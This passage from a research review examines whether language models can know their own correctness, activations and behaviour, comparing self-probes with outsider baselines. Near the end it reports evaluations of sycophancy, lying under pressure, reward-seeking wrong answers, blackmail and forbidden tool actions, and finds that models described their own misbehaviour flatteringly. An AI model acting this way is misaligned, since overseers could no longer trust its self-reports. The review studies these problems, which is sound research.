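| Mintaka | no yes/no or number questions | 64.06 | 75.70 | 11.64 |
| Mintaka | the same, in new domains | 61.62 | 72.79 | 11.17 |
| Explain | original | 69.40 | 84.68 | 15.28 |
| Explain | new domains | 61.89 | 68.55 | 6.66 |

The main finding still holds after these corrections. On the four original datasets, the baseline achieved between 56% and 84% of the probe's gain over chance. The claim that the remainder grows once shortcuts are removed holds for ParaRel and HotpotQA, barely holds for Mintaka, and fails for Explain, where the remainder fell by more than half.

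The remainder also depends on the choice of score. On HotpotQA without comparison questions, it is 17.80 points of AUROC but only 0.28 points of accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide here because LLaMA got 71% of these questions wrong.

LLaMA's confidence gave a more promising result. When the model was told to answer in one word, its confidence scored 69.23 on the original ParaRel test and 73.12 on the new domains, where it beat the hidden-state probe. Confidence seems to depend much less on the domain than the probe does.

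### How well known the subject is

The remainder may also include information that an outsider could get but sBERT lacks, such as how famous a question's subject is. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by having LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

They divided the model's errors into two kinds. A model that has learned little about a person may name a plausible city as their birthplace, which they call an unassociated error. A model that has learned a lot about Obama may give Chicago as his birthplace because it strongly links the two, which they call an associated error. To tell these apart, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name while it predicted the next word. They counted an error as associated if this changed the predictions by more than it did on average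 for correct answers. They found 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The researchers then tried to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. Their simplest predictor was the average number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which anyone can look up without running the model. These are the AUROCs on the usual scale:

| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
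|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Predicting unassociated errors from page views gave most of the improvement over chance that the hidden state gave. A probe that detects these errors may therefore be detecting little more than how obscure the subject is. LLaMA answered correctly for only 5% of the least popular subjects, compared with 52% of the most popular ones.

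Associated errors mostly concern well-known subjects, so page views don't help predict them. The hidden state does contain extra information here, though 0.69 is a modest score. It is hard to know how much of that information is private because page views are such a limited baseline. A classifier that read the statements might learn, for example, that LLaMA makes more mistakes about birthplaces than about other facts.

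Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. Their method of sorting errors makes this result somewhat more likely, because they classed errors as "associated" when the model relied on the subject as heavily as it does for correct answers. But associated errors and correct answers also looked similar on measures not used in the sorting, such as the size of the hidden states at the subject's name.

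The difference affected how well the researchers could train LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors.

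### Predictors trained on another model's record

A language model of similar size is a stronger outside observer than sBERT or a count of page views, because it has learned many of the same facts. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) repeated Kadavath and colleagues' second test with newer models. They recorded which questions each model got right on MMLU, the broad academic test, and trained models to predict these results from the questions. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 questions and scored it on about 3,500 others.

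Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Qwen's answers would be correct (AUROC 0.763 versus 0.732), but it was also slightly better at predicting whether Llama's would be (0.753 versus 0.747). Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction in this or other comparisons, and concluded that models have little private information about their own correctness.

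A stronger model may be better at predicting both models' results, which could hide a small advantage in predicting itself. Averaging the advantage over both models in a pair removes this effect, because the stronger model's general skill raises its own advantage and lowers the weaker model's by the same amount. The table gives this average for every pair in the two studies with published AUROCs for predictions from the question alone.

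| First and second model | First model's advantage on itself | Second model's advantage on itself | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.013 | Kadavath and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.013 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.009 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | −0.032 | 0.042 | 0.005 | Xiao and colleagues |

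All four averages are positive, which hints at a small self-advantage, but differences this small could easily be chance.

Even if the advantage is real, it matters less in practice than having a good predictor. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models at once, this time with each model's answer visible, and called the result a generalized correctness model. Its AUROC averaged 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on a single model's record. It predicted Qwen3-8B's results better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record did (0.867 against 0.835). It also predicted the results of Phi-3-mini, whose record it had never seen, better than a predictor trained on that model did (0.876 against 0.853).

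This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it may seem, because the shared predictor had eight times as many training examples, and a predictor that is given the answer can partly grade it using its own knowledge of the subject. With the answers hidden, the shared predictor was still about 2 points more accurate than the single-model predictors. The same questions often seem to be hard for different models, so one model's record helps predict another's.

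### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this overlap could hide real self-knowledge. Suppose a model's hidden states reveal whether it is about to recall a fact successfully. If a second model usually knows the same facts, signs of success in its hidden states will also predict the first model's success. An observer could therefore use the second model's private information to predict the first model's success as well as the first model can.

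The researchers compared Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They trained linear probes to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly. A self-probe used the target's own hidden states at the end of the question, while an external probe used another model's hidden states for the same question. They define the premium gap as how much better the self-probe performed than the best external probe.

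On the full test sets, Gemma had a small advantage in predicting its own correctness on factual questions. Llama and Qwen had none, and no model had one in mathematics. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

The researchers therefore retested the probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. If they had, the two models' results would have been opposites throughout the training data, and an external probe could have succeeded by detecting whether its own model was right and predicting the opposite for the other model.

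A premium gap now appeared for all three models on all three factual datasets, but not in mathematics. More flexible probes gave the same pattern. On factual questions, the gap was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model. This would fit a signal from the model retrieving facts from memory.

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5% of the distance between the best external probe and a perfect score, so the gap in AUROC is smaller. When they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, most of the factual gaps were between 0.015 and 0.034. Gemma's gap on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining distance, which implies that the best external probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. These scores are averages over layers, and the gap was larger in the best layer, at 0.081. Still, the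 self-probes were only slightly better than chance on the questions where self-knowledge should help most.

Choosing questions by disagreement may also put the external probes at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a target model and a peer are both right on 400 and both wrong on 400, the target alone is right on 100, and the peer alone is right on 100. Suppose also that the peer's hidden states can be used to predict perfectly whether the peer will be right, but contain no other information. A probe trained on them will learn to predict that the target is right whenever the peer is. It will be correct on 800 of the 1,000 questions, but wrong on all 200 where the models disagree. A self-probe that learned nothing would get about half of those 200 right, and would seem to have a large advantage.

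The real probes are much less extreme, but the same effect could contribute to the gap. The researchers considered the related objection that questions on which models disagree are simply harder or unusual. They replied that this should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage. But the same pattern would appear if the external probes were tracking their own model's chances of success.

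The mathematics results are inconclusive, even though the researchers chose those problems in the same way. The disadvantage arises only if the peer's hidden states contain information specific to its own success. In mathematics there may be little such information at the end of the question, because the models have yet to write out a long solution in which much can go wrong. Ashuach and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a mathematics problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can read.

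The factual gap is therefore reasonable evidence that some models' hidden states contain information specific to their own success. But its size doesn't measure how much of this information the target has, because part of the gap may come from the peer's information being misleading. A fairer test would use an observer whose answers weren't used to choose the questions, such as a text classifier trained on the target's record of right and wrong answers.

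Much of what the self-probes detect may also be familiarity with the subject. In a further experiment, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave these to the target model in a standard sentence, and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On the factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' gain over chance, although the model could no longer tell what the original question was.

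## Reporting labels taken from the model's own activations

Whether a model answers correctly depends on the facts as well as on the model. In a more direct test of self-knowledge, researchers calculate a label from the model's activations and then ask the model to report it. No person assigned the label and nothing in the prompt defines it, so a correct report may seem to require the model to inspect its own activations.

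Li Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced this test in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live score calculated from their brain activity, such as a fear score while they look at pictures of spiders, and try to change it. The version for language models has five steps:

1. The researchers take 1,200 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person accounts of acceptable and unacceptable behavior. In one, the speaker tells a crying baby that they love her. In another, the speaker tells her that they hate her.
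2. The model reads 600 of the sentences. At each layer, the researchers average the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence, which gives one vector per sentence.
3. They choose a direction in that layer's activations. One option is the direction that a linear probe uses to separate acceptable from unacceptable behavior. The other is a principal component, which they find without any moral labels. The first principal component is the direction in which the sentences' vectors vary most, the second is the direction of most remaining variation, and so on.
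4. They measure how far the vector of each of the other 600 sentences extends in the chosen direction. Sentences above the median get the label 1 and the rest get 0.
5. In a new prompt, they show the model a series of these sentences with their labels and ask it to label another one. The prompt describes the label only as "the score of the activation of your brain".

If w is the direction, h̄ is the sentence's average vector and θ is the median, the rule is:

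label = 1 if w · h̄ > θ, otherwise 0

Llama 3.1 8B reported the labels more accurately as the prompt included more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and reported it best. It also beat chance on principal components and did better on the early ones, which account for more of the variation. A linear classifier with full access to the activations did much better than the model on every direction. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activations, and called this part a "metacognitive space".

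They call this monitoring because the labels specify one internal quantity, and they think the model has to track that quantity to predict the labels. They used the principal components to test a simpler explanation, that the model was just judging whether each sentence was moral. Most of the components had little overlap with the moral direction and no clear meaning, yet the model could report some of them.

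The weakness in this argument is that the sentence determines the hidden states, so it also determines the label. A model could learn which kinds of sentence get a 1 without consulting the activations behind the labels. This would be easy for the moral direction, because the researchers trained the probe to match people's moral judgments. A model that recognized the pattern could judge each new sentence morally and would usually get the label right. The principal components are harder to interpret, but even one that researchers can't interpret may correlate with something visible in the text, such as sentence length.

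Ji-An and colleagues partly anticipated this. They don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning, and they say their test has the advantage of specifying exactly which internal quantity the model should report. But the model could report that quantity correctly by inferring it from the sentence.

### Predicting the labels from word embeddings

Singh and colleagues tested this with an input-only baseline for the principal components. They averaged the layer-0 embeddings of a sentence's tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the average. Averaging discards word order, so the probe receives little more information than roughly which words the sentence contains. They trained separate probes for each layer's labels, using 100, 200, 300 or 400 sentences, and compared them with the model given the same number of examples in its prompt.

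The probes typically matched or beat both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. These results are for the first principal component, and Singh and colleagues report similar results for the others. The comparison is unusually fair because the baseline learned from no more labeled sentences than the prompt contained. The baseline also used far less computation, so the models' reports fail Song and colleagues' stricter standard for introspection too.

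The probe and the model may have been right about different sentences. The published scores are also averaged over all layers, which could hide an advantage for the model in later layers. A layer-0 probe should do especially well in early layers, where hidden states have changed little from the embeddings. Scores for each layer, with conditional probing, would address both problems. Without them, the experiment provides no evidence that the model used anything beyond the words.

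Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. In one version, the model wrote a new sentence that should get a given label. In the other, the researchers supplied the sentence and the model had to shift its activations while processing it. Models had some success at both, but the effect was much smaller when the sentence was supplied. Singh and colleagues see this as ordinary controlled writing, because a model that has identified what the sentences labeled 1 have in common can write another. Their account explains the larger effect, but not the smaller one, where the model wrote nothing. The smaller effect may have come from the instruction to imitate one group of examples, because any earlier text can change how a model processes a later sentence.

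### Labels from a direction without meaning

Singh and colleagues used a different control for the moral direction. Before training the probe, they randomly shuffled the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels so that they were unrelated to the sentences. The probe still produced a direction in the model's activations, which they used to label new sentences. They reasoned that if the model could read its activations, it should be able to report this direction too. The model's accuracy fell close to that of always giving the more common label.

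They argue that shuffling leaves the sentences with almost no information about the labels. This is true of the shuffled labels used to train the probe. But the labels in the prompt came from measuring new hidden states along the probe's direction. Each sentence determines its hidden states, so it still determines its label, though shuffling made the link obscure.

It may also have made the labels very hard to learn, even for a model that could read its activations perfectly, because the model has to infer from the examples which direction the researchers chose. Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers. If hidden states varied equally and independently in all 4,096 directions, a simple linear classifier that read them directly and trained on 400 labeled examples would label only about 58% of new sentences correctly. If they varied in only 10 directions, it would get about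 94%. Real hidden states fall somewhere in between. A direction that separates acceptable from unacceptable behavior probably follows a few strong patterns, whereas a probe that has to fit random labels probably combines many weak ones.

The model's failure therefore fits both accounts. Singh and colleagues take it as a sign that the model had been learning the moral task. Ji-An and colleagues could reply that they had already found that directions without clear meaning are harder to report. They also point to neuroscience experiments in which subjects learned to control a signal more easily when it followed the usual patterns of their brain activity.

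One possible objection to the control was that the probe had fewer training sentences than the hidden states had dimensions, so it could fit any labels. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with enough sentences, using a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts, and got the same result. This doesn't settle whether the direction could be learned from the examples in the prompt. A fair test would use a direction that a probe can learn from the relevant layer's hidden states, given as many examples as the prompt holds, but that an input-only baseline can't. The model's success at reporting such a direction would be good evidence of privileged access, and failure would count against it. The layer-0 probes are the stronger of Singh and colleagues' two controls, because their success doesn't depend on the model failing at a task that may be too hard.

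### Conflicts between stored and stated facts

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to look for a proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to form beliefs, act on them and monitor them. They define a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model treats it as true.

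Their prompts contradict facts the model has learned. One prompt states that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and then asks who manufactured it. The stored answer is Nissan and the stated answer is Fiat. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and the researchers record its hidden states at every layer for each token it writes.

To find out what a hidden state represents, they use a method called Patchscopes. They run the model again on the text "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replace the vector for "x" with the recorded hidden state, and let the model continue writing. They repeat this with the replacement at several different layers. The hidden state scores 1 for Nissan if any of the continuations mentions Nissan, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the belief dominance of Nissan:

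BD = (number of hidden states that score 1) / (number of tokens × number of layers)

This measure carries information beyond the wording of the model's reasoning. The difference between the two answers' scores predicted the model's final answer in 90% of cases, while counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning predicted it in 72.8%.

For the self-report test, the researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high clusters. They showed the model 30 labeled prompts, ten from each cluster, and asked it to label 810 others. They did this separately for the stored and the stated answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.42 and 0.54, where random guessing would give 0.33.

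The hidden states behind these labels came from a separate run, in which the model typically wrote 70 to 100 tokens of reasoning. In the self-report test, the model gives a label without writing any reasoning, so most of the states it is supposed to report don't yet exist when it answers. Even if it scored perfectly, it would be closer to predicting future processing than to reading its present activations.

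Singh and colleagues obtained the original labels and trained two linear probes, each on the layer-0 embeddings of just two names. One received the question's subject and the stated answer (Infiniti QX and Fiat), and the other received the stored and stated answers (Nissan and Fiat). The probes did not receive the rest of the prompt, so they could not detect that there was a conflict.

| Predictor | Llama, stored answer | Llama, stated answer | Gemma, stored answer | Gemma, stated answer |
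|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on subject and stated answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on stored and stated answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Both probes beat the model in every column. Both models' stated answers did worse than always giving the most common label, though this comparison is somewhat harsh because the examples in the prompt were balanced. On a balanced test set, where guessing gives 0.33, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.47 and the probes between 0.48 and 0.54. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detect how common the names are, since models recall facts about common names better and follow the prompt less when they do.

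This baseline had advantages that the baseline for the ethics sentences lacked. It trained on 450 items, while the model was given 30. The way the data was split may also have helped it. Singh and colleagues describe dividing 900 items at random into two halves. The items consist of 300 questions in three versions, which present the false statement without a source or attribute it to either an encyclopedia or an anonymous Reddit post. If the three versions of a question contain the same names, about three quarters of the test items would have had an exact copy of their input in the training half. The probes could then have scored well partly by memorizing names. The model had no such help, because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used different names in their examples and test items. Splitting the data by question would show how much any repeated names raised the probes' scores.

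### Replies to the input-only explanation

A later version of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' paper doesn't cite Singh and colleagues, but it includes several tests that bear on their objection. One checks whether the model relies on how the prompt presents the false statement. When the examples and the test items used different presentations, accuracy was 0.45, compared with 0.47 normally. This makes it unlikely that the model was just reacting to phrases such as "Encyclopedia Britannica". The result doesn't address Singh and colleagues' objection, because their probes used only the names.

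In another test, each model predicted the other's labels as well as its own. This is more relevant, because a cue in the names should help with both. The researchers used 356 of 1,000 cases, and each model predicted its own labels better. But they chose only cases where Gemma's score was strong and Llama's was weak, so the two models' labels were distributed differently. A model that tended to give the kind of label common in its own set would seem to know itself. Choosing cases where the models differ may also put each at a disadvantage in predicting the other, as in Ashuach and colleagues' test. It would be useful to train an input-only baseline on each model's labels and score it on the same 356 cases.

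The strongest reply is an intervention in which the researchers left the text unchanged but added to the model's activations a hidden state that represented the stated answer. Gemma then labeled the stated answer "high" in 47% of cases instead of 17%, and Llama in 24% instead of 7%. Adding a hidden state for an unrelated name moved the average label by 0.09, compared with 0.52 for the stated answer. A predictor given only the text could not have predicted these changes, because the text stayed the same.

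Singh and colleagues reply that this could happen without any monitoring. If the model calculates its label from how it represents the two names, strengthening one of those representations will change the label. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing of the added content could explain the shift. They also acknowledge some circularity, because they chose the added vectors with the same measure that defines the labels. The intervention does show that the reports depend on the model's internal states, but this would also be true under Singh and colleagues' explanation.

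### Putting activations into words

Patchscopes is one of a group of methods, often called verbalization, that translate activations into ordinary language. The model under study is the target, and the model that describes its activations is the verbalizer. They may be two copies of the same model. Verbalization could reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in the target's output, but a fluent description may contain only information already in the prompt.

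*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a standard benchmark of simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. The target reads a text that mentions the subject, and the verbalizer has to answer a question about that subject from the target's activations. In the baseline, the verbalizer gets the text itself and no activations. LIT, the other verbalization method in the comparison, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

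| Method | What the verbalizer receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | activations of every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. Reading the activations gave no overall advantage over reading the text, although LIT beat the baseline for Llama on athletes' sports and positions. The verbalizer was a copy of the target and knew the same facts, so the baseline isn't an outsider in the usual sense. Its success shows that a method can do well on this benchmark without the activations, by asking the model directly.

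The verbalizer might still have used the target's knowledge when it had the activations. To check whether it could have relied on the text alone, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy also scored 0.64 on average. The activations evidently contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to recover it and answer from its own knowledge.

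In a further experiment, they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target lacked. Its descriptions often reflected its own knowledge, so a verbalizer can attribute knowledge to a target that doesn't have it. This is less of a concern for Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' measure, which uses the same model in both roles. But their prompts include the stated answer, so a hidden state that scores 1 for that answer may partly reflect the prompt text.

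The best positive evidence comes from Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025). In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they say a model has privileged access if, when trained to explain its own computations, it does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. In their main experiment, an explainer receives a direction from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and describes what text activates it, for example "city names". The training directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many directions that are easier to interpret.

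The table gives results for new directions of this kind and for whole hidden states, which the explainers had not trained on. A judge model scored the descriptions of directions by comparing them with reference descriptions. The scores for hidden states are correlations, multiplied by 100, between the actual activation on a range of texts and the activation predicted from the description.

| Explainer | New directions | Whole hidden states |
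|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained it. It matched the method in the last row with only 0.8% of the training data, so training seems to have taught it more than how to look up similar cases. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites the study as evidence that models need less training data to explain themselves than to explain other models.

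Singh and colleagues accept the results but attribute them to the models' architecture. A model already processes vectors in its own format, while another model must first learn to translate them. The 70B model's scores support this explanation. Its vectors are longer than the target's, so it needs an extra layer to convert the target's vectors. When the researchers first trained that layer to match the two models' activations on the same text, the 70B model's score on whole hidden states rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The other Llama 8B models also did about as well as the target on new directions, so the advantage seems to come from using a similar format rather than from being the same model. Whether this counts as privileged access depends partly on how the term is defined, but it isn't evidence that the target was monitoring itself.

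An input-only baseline could help with the whole hidden states, which came from passages of web text. Someone who read a passage might guess a good description without the vector. The baseline can't help with the sparse autoencoder's directions, because the explainer receives a vector without any text.

Belinda Li and colleagues also report a self-advantage on a task where the explainer receives only text. The explainer reads a question that includes a hint, such as "Hint: B", and predicts whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. There are no vectors to translate, so Singh and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply directly. But in this task a model predicts its own behavior instead of reporting its activations, and an input-only classifier could be trained on the same examples.

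## Predicting the model's own behavior

Predictions of a model's behavior are easier to check than reports about its activations, because researchers only have to run the model and see what it does. They are also easier for an outsider to make, especially one who has a long record of the model's past replies.

### Training a second model on the same record

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave the outsider such a record. Several later studies have adapted their design, which has five steps:

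1. A model, M1, answers many prompts, and the researchers record its replies.
2. They work out a simple property of each reply, such as its second character, or whether it favors a short-term or a long-term option.
3. They fine-tune M1 to predict these properties. The questions ask what the second character of its output would be, for example, if it received a certain prompt. M1 has to answer without writing out the reply.
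4. They fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same questions with the same correct answers, so M2 learns about M1 from M1's record.
5. They compare how well the two models predict M1's replies to new prompts.

For instance, if M1 would complete "the summit of Mount" with "Everest", the correct prediction for the second character is "v". Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time after training on a record of that behavior. The GPT-4 models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

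Llama's 48.5% is hard to judge without the score for always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues mark this baseline in their main charts but don't print its value. A later replication shows how high it can be. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, trained four newer models in the same way on about 30,000 examples:

| Model | Most common answer | Before training | After training |
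|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Before training, Llama barely beat the constant answer and Qwen did worse than it. After training, all four models beat it easily. But a constant answer is a very weak baseline, and the replication reports no M2 results. A text classifier trained on the same 30,000 examples might have improved a lot too.

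M1 may have outperformed M2 in the original study because it learned the record of its own behavior more thoroughly. To test this, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it further to change that behavior, without any more training in self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized its record would have kept predicting its old behavior. This is good evidence against memorization, but it doesn't show how well another model would have done after seeing the same new examples.

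The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. M1 could not beat the constant answer for some properties, most of which depended on a long reply. Models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, which here meant whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers. The training did not clearly improve results on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a broader test of a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

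### Self-simulation and the limits of a second model

Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 may work by self-simulation, which would explain the trouble with long replies. M1 would start to compute its reply as if it had received the prompt, then read off the second character instead of writing out the reply. A model can do this for a word or two in a single pass, but probably not for a whole story.

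Self-simulation would also give M1 an advantage. Suppose both models simulate their own replies perfectly and report the second character. M1 is always right about its own reply, while M2 is right about M1's reply only when the two replies share that character. M1 would have privileged access by Singh and colleagues' standard without any second-order computation.

M2 is still a much stronger predictor than a word counter or a small text classifier, because it has general knowledge and can use its own likely reply as a first guess at M1's. M1 might beat a word counter just because it is a capable language model, but that explanation is much less plausible when M1 beats GPT-4o.

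But M2's own habits can bias its predictions, a problem that a text classifier doesn't have. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's preliminary tests, models read the questions from a knowledge test and predicted how a named model would score on each subject. Their predictions correlated 0.28 with their own scores and only 0.21 with the named model's scores. The safest control would train both a language model and a text classifier on M1's record and compare M1 with whichever did better.

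### Judgments about grammar

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar M1 and M2 were. Models trained on different data behave differently, so M1 may predict itself best because no other model resembles it closely enough. A fairer test would use an observer nearly identical to M1.

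They therefore tested 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting point. The models compared pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The researchers measured each model's preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

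direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure compared the probabilities the model gave to two possible answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should follow those probabilities more closely than they follow a near-identical model's.

The researchers found no such effect on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The answers correlated about as well with the probabilities of a near-identical model, and only 0.03 less with those of unrelated models. After adjusting for how similar the models' probabilities were, the researchers found that the answers fitted the model's own probabilities slightly worse than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same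 result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that all the models could have learned.

The adjustment has a slight weakness. A model's probabilities correlate perfectly with themselves, so every self-comparison is at the top of the similarity scale, where a straight-line fit is least reliable. The direct comparison between near-identical models avoids this problem and is more convincing.

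But the prompts asked about English, not about the model. A model that knows a sentence is ungrammatical should say so whatever probability it assigns to the sentence. The models also weren't trained for the task, whereas Binder and colleagues saw strong self-prediction only after fine-tuning. The results are good evidence that a model's answers about grammar don't reveal its probabilities, which matters to linguists who use such questions. They are weaker evidence about whether a model could report its own behavior if asked about it.

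### Asking about general tendencies

Someone deciding whether to trust a model usually cares more about general tendencies, such as how often the model gives in to pushback, than about the second character of one reply. Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of such tendencies on nine evaluations. Seven covered demographic bias, sycophancy, academic knowledge, choosing wrong answers for extra points, misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two used a simulated airline help desk and counted forbidden actions and transfers to a human. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, entering each frontier model once with reasoning on and once with it off, for twelve entries in total.

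Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user insists on a different one. The model predicts a rate for each condition. Its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a good score depends on predicting where it is more likely to give in. The table shows averages over models and evaluations.

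| What the predictor receives | Whose behavior the question concerns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | the model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's rates on other conditions | the model itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, given to a different model | the tested model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | the model itself | 0.24 |
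| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, given to the other models | each of those models itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | no question asked | 0.53 |

When models were asked to describe themselves, their answers gave almost no useful information about where they would misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. Predictions improved when the models saw the exact test items, but they were just as good when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general, even when asked about themselves.

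The 0.35 correlation from other models' answers makes self-prediction look worse than it is, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes errors that individual models make. A fairer test uses one model's answers at a time. On average, a model's answers correlated 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with the behavior of other models, an advantage of only 0.02.

One could also object that a model may answer a question about AI agents in general by imagining what it would do itself. The general question would then elicit a self-report, and accurate answers to it would not count against self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar removed "you" from both the question and the description of the situation, and asking about the model itself still gave no advantage. This helps answer the objection, but a model may still work out its own response when it reads a test item, however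 the question is worded. The advantage of only 0.02 is a better answer, because answers based on self-simulation should fit the model's own behavior best.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. On six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models that saw only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher. Frontier models were no better at describing themselves than smaller ones, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

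### How much a model could have known

A low correlation can also come from noisy measurements. If researchers estimate a rate from 20 questions, even a model with perfect knowledge of its tendencies would not match the estimate exactly. Blandfort and Pawar calculate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation to be expected even from a perfect predictor. They simulate pairs of repeated measurements, find how strongly the two correlate, and take the square root. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.90. They leave out cases where the repeats correlate below 0.5. Self-predictions with the exact items typically reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains little of their poor performance.

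Models may also behave so similarly that there is little for self-knowledge to add. To estimate how much of a model's behavior is its own, the researchers compare its rates with the average rates of the other models:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the noise ceiling. The share was about 0.04 for academic knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for forbidden actions at the airline help desk. A failure of self-prediction therefore means little for academic knowledge and much more for forbidden actions. The estimate depends on which other models are compared, and it is an upper limit, since a model might behave in a distinctive way that it cannot report.

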